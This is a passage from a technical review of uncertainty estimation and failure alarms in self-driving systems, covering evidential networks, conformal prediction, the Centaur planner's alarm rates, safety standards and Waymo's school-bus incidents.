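The ensemble and dropout scores were worse than chance, meaning that the predictions varied less on a typical motorcycle than on a typical ordinary cell. The evidential scores without stand-ins were better but still had an AUPRC below 0.001. Most of the improvement came from the bicycles, which look a lot like motorcycles. When the researchers used traffic cones, movable objects and motorcycles as stand-ins for road barriers, the new method's AUPRC fell to 0.215 and 0.153 for the two designs. This is still hundreds of times the AUPRC without stand-ins for one design and over a hundred times for the other.

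Neither test covers a confident error on a rare trailer. Trailers are a known class, and the benchmark tested only the aleatoric scores for errors on known classes. It tested the epistemic scores only on classes that the researchers had treated as unknown. The same design could test rarity by keeping ten correctly labeled motorcycles in the training data, then a hundred, then a thousand, and recording how the evidence changed.

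The new method also gives more weight to training examples with little evidence, by multiplying their loss by

$$1+\xi\,\frac{C}{\alpha_0}$$

where ξ sets the strength. An example with no evidence has a weight of 1 + ξ, and one with plenty has a weight close to 1. This helps with rare examples that the network already finds unfamiliar. The pooled vans have a great deal of evidence for the wrong answer, so their weight would hardly change.

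Evidential networks run much faster than ensembles or dropout. With Lift-Splat-Shoot, the new method took 56 milliseconds per input, about the same as an ordinary network, while the ensemble took 147 milliseconds and dropout took 457.

### Complex scenes and large errors

The year before the self-play experiment in simulated traffic, Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, applied the evidential approach to the future positions of road users. For each coordinate, their network outputs a predicted value and three further numbers, ν, α and β, which describe how uncertain the mean and variance of the position are. From these it computes

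$$U_{\text{aleatoric}}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad U_{\text{epistemic}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, which acts like a number of past observations. If the aleatoric variance is one square metre, the epistemic variance is 0.1 square metres for ν = 10 and 2 square metres for ν = 0.5. The network also outputs a Dirichlet distribution over several possible paths. The final score for each road user mixes both kinds of uncertainty. It adds the two variances, averages the sum over each path and multiplies the result by the uncertainty about which path is right.

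In example scenes from Argoverse 2, scores were highest for a car that might or might not yield to a nearby pedestrian, for jerky driving, and for drivers whose next move depended on someone else's. The largest errors came mostly from fast driving along a straight lane, where small mistakes add up over the longer distance. A 2% error in predicted speed puts the position off by 3.6 metres after six seconds at 30 metres per second, but by only 0.6 metres at five metres per second.

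The researchers conclude that uncertainty and error identify different scenes. Their handful of examples does not show how often this happens, but it does show that the definition of failure matters. An error of 3.6 metres on an empty motorway may be harmless, while a much smaller error beside a pedestrian may be dangerous. An evaluator who counts every error above three metres as a failure would penalise an uncertainty score for being low in the motorway scene and give it no credit for being high in the pedestrian scene.

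The score also seems to reflect the amount of training data to some extent. A two-dimensional plot of the network's features shows higher uncertainty where examples are sparse, though such plots distort distances. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on half the data and then added another quarter. Choosing the additional scenes by uncertainty or by true error gave an average error of 0.81 metres for the nearest predicted path, compared with 0.85 for choosing them at random.

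To measure how well uncertainty ranks the errors, the paper reports the area under a curve that tracks the error as the program rejects the most uncertain predictions. A lower area is better. The evidential network had the lowest area for the nearest path, 0.32, against 0.37 for the ordinary network it was based on. But its average error was also lower, at 0.83 metres against 1.06. Dividing each area by the model's average error gives 0.39 for the evidential network and 0.35 for the ordinary one, so by this measure the evidential network's advantage came from better predictions, not better ranking.

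### A second model that predicts errors

The most direct way to predict errors is to train a model on them. Developers run the trained network on labelled examples, record the error e on each one, and train a second model g to predict that error from the network's features:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g\sum_n\big(g(z_n)-e_n\big)^2$$

The best possible g outputs the average error among inputs with the same features, including errors that every network in an ensemble would share. If five detectors all limit their boxes to 12 metres, they agree on every 25-metre trailer, but a second model can learn that their boxes for such trailers are 13 metres too short.

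A network's own variance output can learn the same thing, but it learns from the training examples. If the network has memorised its ten trailers, its errors on them are close to zero, and so is the variance. The second model can learn from examples the first never trained on, where the errors are still visible. For classifiers, Corbière proposes predicting the probability that the first network gives to the true class, which is low when that network is confidently wrong.

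Examples held out for the second model can't be used to train the first network, which is a greater loss when examples are rare. If developers randomly set aside a fifth of the vehicles, the second model receives two of the ten trailers on average, and none about 11% of the time. Developers could instead split the data into five parts and train five copies of the first network, each leaving out a different part. This gives a held-out error for every trailer but takes about five times as much computation to train.

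If the detector gets 5% of 100,000 vehicles wrong, the ten errors on trailers make up only 0.2% of its errors, so learning what distinguishes the trailers would also barely reduce the second model's training loss. If its features don't separate the trailers from ordinary trucks, it predicts the same typical error for both. Giving the second model other inputs, such as raw lidar points, might restore the missing cue. The second model also needs retraining whenever an update changes the first network's mistakes.

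Driving tests of this approach are scarce. Marvi and colleagues used it as a baseline, with a small network that predicts an ordinary trajectory predictor's errors from its features. With error averaged over all predicted paths, weighted by probability, the area under the rejection curve fell from 1.13 using the predictor's own uncertainty to 1.09 using the network's scores. On the older Argoverse 1 dataset, it fell from 0.74 to 0.70. The trajectory predictions were the same in both cases, so these gains of about 4% and 5% come from a better ranking.

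The paper gives two different areas for the learned score on Argoverse 2 for the error of the nearest path. Its table gives 0.39, slightly worse than the predictor's own 0.37, while its text gives 0.3, which would be the best result. The researchers note that a learned score depends heavily on which error it is trained on. These results do not separate rare errors from common ones, so they do not show whether the second model caught biases that disagreement misses.

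### Comparing scores across networks and tasks

Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *U-SEG*, examined how far such results carry over from one network or dataset to another. They compared Monte Carlo dropout, repeated runs on flipped or rescaled images, predictions from earlier video frames, and combinations of these. The baseline was a single run of the same network with whichever uncertainty measure works best for it. They did not test deep ensembles, density or evidential outputs.

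The experiments cover 39 configurations, three types of backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) and two datasets, Cityscapes and the simulated VIPER. The researchers also tested each network on the dataset it wasn't trained on. In some tasks the network assigned a class to every pixel, and in others (called panoptic segmentation) it also had to separate individual objects, such as two parked cars.

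No method was best overall. Flipping and rescaling was simple and effective for many tasks. Combining methods helped mainly with calibration when the network only had to label pixels. For finding images with poor panoptic results, the single run was often best. Using earlier frames worked very well for detecting unknown objects, but partly because the researchers had added the objects only to the current frame, so comparing it with earlier frames would reveal them. Relative to the baseline, results ranged from losses of 100% or more to gains of about 75%, depending on the dataset, backbone and task. Absolute performance fell sharply when the network moved to the other dataset.

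The accuracy of the underlying network strongly affected the failure detection results. The study ranks images by uncertainty, computes the average error among the images kept, and averages that error as the share of images kept goes from none to all. Lower values are better. This measure mixes the network's accuracy with the quality of its uncertainty scores. For example, a hypothetical network that fails on 10% of images and has random uncertainty scores gets 0.10, while one that fails on 40% but ranks every failure as more uncertain than every success gets 0.09.

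Smith and Ferrie saw this effect in their results. Adding more earlier frames introduced alignment errors, which worsened segmentation and, with it, failure detection, while calibration changed little. The DINOv2 backbone, which had done well in an earlier competition, scored 55.7 on the Cityscapes panoptic task, compared with 62.1 for the older ResNet50. Smith and Ferrie think this lower accuracy probably contributed to DINOv2's weak failure detection. Comparing uncertainty scores fairly requires holding the predictions fixed, as in the test of the learned error score.

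The study also evaluates whole images. A child's feet covering 500 pixels make up about 0.02% of a Cityscapes image, which has about 2.1 million pixels. If the network labelled those pixels "road" and got everything else right, the image would count as one of its best results, and a low uncertainty score would improve the failure detection result.

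## From an uncertainty score to a usable alarm

An uncertainty score is useful in a car only if its alarms are right often enough to act on. In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) reported how often such alarms were right and how the car drove when it acted on them.

The base planner, Hydra-MDP, chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 trajectories, each four seconds long. For every trajectory, it predicts how well the car would avoid collisions, stay on the road, make progress, ride comfortably and keep a safe time to collision. It combines these five predictions into one score, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest score.

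The entropy of these numbers could serve as an uncertainty score, but many of the trajectories are nearly identical. On an empty straight road, hundreds of slightly different ways of driving straight ahead would all score well, and the entropy would be high although the decision is obvious. The researchers' score, Cluster Entropy, compares directions instead. A program samples 100 trajectories, favouring those that usually score well, and picks five of them as anchors: sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right. It assigns each of the 100 to the nearest anchor, adds up the predicted scores in each group and divides by the total. With pₐ as the resulting share for direction a,

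$$H = -\sum_{a=1}^{5} p_a \ln p_a$$

This is 0 if one direction has the whole score and reaches its maximum of ln 5, about 1.61, if all five have equal shares. Sima and colleagues set the threshold at half the maximum, 0.8.

An even split between "forward" and "slight left" has an entropy of 0.69, which raises no alarm, while a split of 60%, 30% and 10% has an entropy of 0.90, which triggers one. The score also barely reflects speed. For the van with a child's feet beneath it, braking behind the van and driving past it would probably both count as "forward", so the entropy could be close to zero even if the planner rated the two equally.

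### How often the alarm was right

The test used navtest, a set of 12,146 frames from recorded drives, chosen for moments when the car's behaviour changes. By the researchers' count, Hydra-MDP failed on 15.6% of them. Cluster Entropy flagged 62.8% of the failures and classified 73.6% of all frames correctly. An alarm that never sounded would have classified 84.4% of frames correctly without flagging any failures.

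The paper does not give the false positive rate, but it follows from the other figures. If π is the base rate of failures, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi T + (1-\pi)(1-F)$$

With π = 0.156, T = 0.628 and an accuracy of 0.736, F is about 24%. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F} \approx \frac{0.098}{0.098+0.206} \approx 32\%$$

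Over the whole test set, that means about 1,190 failures caught, 705 missed and 2,500 false alarms.

The same calculation works for the other scores in the paper and its supplement. Semantic Entropy groups trajectories by their predicted scores instead of their directions. The evidential score comes from a different planner, TransFuser, which outputs a single path and failed on 24.1% of frames. The last two columns are derived.

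| Score | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster Entropy | 0.8 | 62.8% | 24% | 32% |
| Semantic Entropy | 0.2 | 75.2% | 41% | 26% |
| Semantic Entropy | 0.8 | 62.5% | 26% | 31% |
| Semantic Entropy | 1.4 | 10.9% | 4% | 32% |
| Evidential (TransFuser) | 0.1 | 47.2% | 69% | 18% |
| Evidential (TransFuser) | 0.5 | 26.9% | 30% | 22% |
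| Evidential (TransFuser) | 0.9 | 7.4% | 9% | 22% |

Raising the Semantic Entropy threshold removes most false alarms, but it removes correct alarms almost as fast. The evidential score flagged successes more often than failures at every published threshold, so a random alarm would have done slightly better.

The paper defines a failure as a plan with an overall score of 0 out of 100, but its failure count is too high for that definition, given Hydra-MDP's average score of 90.3 on navtest. If 15.6% of the plans had scored zero, the average could not have exceeded 84.4. Based on Hydra-MDP's scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, at most about 4% of its plans could have scored zero. The researchers must have used a broader definition or a different set of results, and the rates in the table apply only to the failures they counted that way.

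### One frame in 100,000

About one navtest frame in six counted as a failure, which is far more than anyone would accept on the road. Suppose a much better planner fails only during one rare event, which occupies one frame in 100,000, and its alarm has the same detection and false-alarm rates. In 100,000 frames, the alarm would catch 0.63 failures on average and sound falsely about 24,400 times, or about 39,000 false alarms for each correct one.

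The calculation assumes that the alarm catches rare failures at the same rate as navtest failures. This is generous, because the planner's scores may all favour the same wrong direction in a rare case. It also assumes that ordinary driving triggers false alarms as often as navtest does. Navtest leaves out much uneventful driving, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary driving could be lower.

The ratio counts each flagged frame as a separate alarm. False alarms come in runs because successive frames show almost the same scene, so a driver would notice far fewer than 24,400 of them. The rare event also lasts for many frames, so grouping frames into episodes reduces both counts. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would remove most false alarms if frames were independent, but a confusing junction stays confusing for several seconds, so its false alarms can still pass.

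For half the alarms to be right at this base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 24% to about one frame in 160,000. At ten frames a second, that is about one false alarm every four and a half hours of driving.

### What the alarms did to the driving

Sima and colleagues tested a fallback similar to ones some developers use on real cars. They picked the 20 trajectories with the best average scores. Whenever the alarm sounded, the program replaced the planned trajectory with the nearest of the 20.

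| | Hydra-MDP alone | With fallback | With test-time updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Staying on the road | 97.8 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Progress | 86.5 | 8.2 | 85.9 |
| Overall score | 90.3 | 64.2 | 92.6 |

The fallback made the plans safer, but the car hardly moved. The overall score of 64.2 overstates how well it drove, because progress makes up only five twelfths of the score once the plan avoids collisions and stays on the road. A stationary car with full marks for everything else would score 58.

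False alarms alone cannot explain the lost progress. The alarm sounded on about 30% of frames, so even if the car made no progress on any of them, the average should have stayed above 56. The paper does not explain the difference. This fallback greatly reduced progress, but the result is a poor basis for estimating how much progress the car would lose at a 30% alarm rate with a gentler response, such as easing off the accelerator.

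The last column shows the researchers' alternative, which uses the uncertainty to adjust the planner while the car drives. The program computes how each weight in the scoring part of the network affects the Cluster Entropy. It averages these gradients over the four previous frames and takes one small step that lowers the entropy:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\cdot\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{\partial H_{t-i}}{\partial\theta}$$

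The step size η is 0.0001, and the layers that process the camera and lidar data stay fixed. In one roundabout scene, Hydra-MDP had chosen a single high-scoring path to the left, into oncoming traffic, although the other paths in its group scored poorly. After the update, it turned right.

The gain was smaller in the official ranking, where three separately trained versions averaged 92.1, against 91.3 for an earlier entry that combined three Hydra-MDP models. With Semantic Entropy, the updates also increased the time per plan from 244 to about 312 milliseconds, though the researchers say separate hardware could compute the gradients. The benchmark scores each four-second plan on its own, so it does not show how the updates would affect a continuous drive.

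Lowering the entropy concentrates the planner's score on one direction but adds no information about which direction is right. In one published example, Hydra-MDP assigned high confidence to a bad path. The update raised the scores of two sharp-left alternatives, but the bad path still scored highest, so the plan stayed the same. If nearly all of the score is already on one wrong direction, the entropy is already low, so the update has little to lower and the alarm doesn't go off.

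Sima and colleagues selected 229 navtest frames of uncommon situations and called the set navsafe. Its ten categories include 51 frames on entry ramps, 39 in bad weather, 11 in which the car must yield, for example to pedestrians, and seven at roundabouts. The updates raised the average score at roundabouts from 32.6 to 76.5 but lowered it from 71.6 to 59.3 where the car had to yield. These averages are rough, since with 11 frames, a single plan that drops from 100 to 0 lowers the average by about nine points. The team also looked for candidate frames by sorting clips by Hydra-MDP's performance, and a different planner will tend to look better on frames chosen partly for Hydra-MDP's mistakes.

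The alarm rates cover only navtest as a whole. The navsafe frames make up less than 2% of navtest, so Cluster Entropy could have missed every failure at a roundabout without noticeably changing the 62.8%.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Sima and colleagues chose their threshold by hand. Conformal prediction sets one from data and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose engineers want an interval that contains a vehicle's true length 90% of the time. They run the finished detector on n vehicles that it did not train on, record the size of each error and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The margin is the k-th error in that list, where

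$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and α is the share of misses they accept, here 10%. With 999 vehicles, k is 900. If the 900th error is 0.9 metres, the car adds 0.9 metres on either side of every predicted length.

If the next vehicle comes from the same mixture as the 999, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 900. This holds for any network, even an overconfident one.

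However, the 90% is an average over the whole mixture of vehicles. If the intervals miss every vehicle in a group that makes up 1% of the total, overall coverage is still 90% as long as they cover 90.9% of the rest, because 0.99 × 0.909 = 0.90. With ten oversized trailers among 100,000 vehicles, missing all ten lowers coverage by 0.01 percentage points. If the detector measures a 25-metre trailer at eight metres, the interval runs from 7.1 to 8.9 metres. The margin cannot serve as an alarm either, because it is the same for every vehicle.

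One reply is to calibrate each kind of situation separately. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, published in December 2025. They divided recorded driving from the nuPlan dataset into four scenarios and computed separate margins for the predicted paths of road users. A prediction counted as covered if the true path stayed inside the region around at least one of the predicted paths for the whole forecast, which lasted up to eight seconds. With a target of 90%, they found:

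| Scenario | Coverage | Average area of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 m² |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 m² |
| Roundabout | 92.8% | 118 m² |
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² |

Three scenarios met the target and lane changes came close. But the average region at an intersection is as large as a 26-by-26-metre square, which would leave a planner few places to route the car.

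Calibrating each scenario separately still averages over the different situations within it, and the four scenarios are broad. "Normal driving" includes the recordings labelled "behind long vehicle", so a car following an oversized trailer would get the same margin as cars in ordinary lanes. The "roundabout" group consists of pick-up and drop-off areas. Shu and colleagues also compute a time after which a forecast is no longer reliable, but they report one value per scenario (1.1 seconds for intersections and 3.9 seconds for normal driving at their recommended setting), so this time does not single out an unusual vehicle at an otherwise ordinary intersection.

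Finer groups soon run out of examples. The rank k cannot exceed n, so a finite margin requires

$$n \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

That means at least nine cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 999 for 99.9%. With ten trailers held out for calibration, the 90% margin is the largest of the ten errors, and the 95% margin is infinite because there are fewer than 19 cases. If the largest error is 17 metres, the car would report a trailer length of eight metres, plus or minus 17.

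The car would also have to recognise the oversized trailer to apply the trailer margin. If the detector classified it as an ordinary truck, the car would apply the truck margin. Separate calibration therefore works best for groups that another source can identify, such as roundabouts marked on a map.

### What safety engineers ask of a monitor

Safety standards start from what the whole car might do wrong. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when every part works as designed. Abrecht and colleagues describe the standard's chain of causes, which fits the trailer example. An oversized trailer crosses the road (the triggering condition) and exposes the network's weakness in detecting such vehicles (a functional insufficiency). The network outputs a box that is too short (an output insufficiency), and the car drives into the trailer's path (hazardous behaviour). A run-time alarm could interrupt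 the chain before the last step.

Under the standard, developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and keep monitoring the cars after release to check their estimate of that risk. Abrecht and colleagues add that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent mild one, which a single average detection rate does not reflect.

In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht set out what a monitor would need, drawing mainly on ISO 26262, the older standard for malfunctioning electronics. Engineers list each dangerous fault separately, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a car or getting an object's heading wrong by less than ten degrees. For each fault, they design a yes-or-no test and define how the car responds. They then measure the test's diagnostic coverage,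 which is the share of such faults it detects. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that measuring this coverage is more promising than trying to prove that an uncertainty value is realistic, because nobody has correct uncertainty values to compare it with.

This is a sensible standard, but it is hard to meet for rare faults. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 99% of the errors on oversized trailers, a team would need about 300 such errors from separate encounters, and the monitor would have to catch all of them. Diagnostic coverage also doesn't account for false alarms, so an alarm that always sounds has 100% coverage.

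Run-time monitors are more common for random faults, such as a failing chip, than for software errors, which engineers are expected to fix if they are reproducible. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that neural network errors are partly like random faults, because moving a pedestrian slightly in an image can change the output unpredictably. Their argument fits borderline cases better than the trailer, where the detector will probably make the same mistake each time.

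### Remote staff and stopped school buses

Public data on how well operators' own monitors work is hard to find. The available numbers mostly concern the people who respond to cars' requests for help. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026).

These figures give a rough limit on false alarms. If each request took an agent one minute and the agents did nothing else, they could answer about 700,000 requests a week. At an average of 20 miles an hour and ten frames a second, the fleet would process about 7.2 billion frames in the same week. The cars could therefore request help on about one frame in 10,000, counting each flagged frame as a separate request. A 24% false positive rate would be more than two thousand times that limit. Senator Markey's office reports that in February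 2026 he asked seven US operators about remote assistance, including how often humans intervene.

A stopped school bus is one uncommon situation that developers know about. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it near children who were getting off. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened its investigation.

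Waymo explained the cause of such incidents that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 update changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as being in the way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA gives for that period, this is about one citation per 1.2 million miles.

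Waymo had installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars in Austin was the first vehicle at the scene to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US transport accident investigator NTSB, the car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

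In Austin, the car stopped and sent the right question to a person, but the safeguard failed because the person answered wrongly. The account does not identify what prompted the question, which could have been a high uncertainty score or a fixed rule for school buses. Neither the account nor the recall report gives any uncertainty values. According to Senator Markey's office, every operator claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but the Austin incident casts doubt on that.

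NHTSA has since opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the recall fixed the problem. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026.
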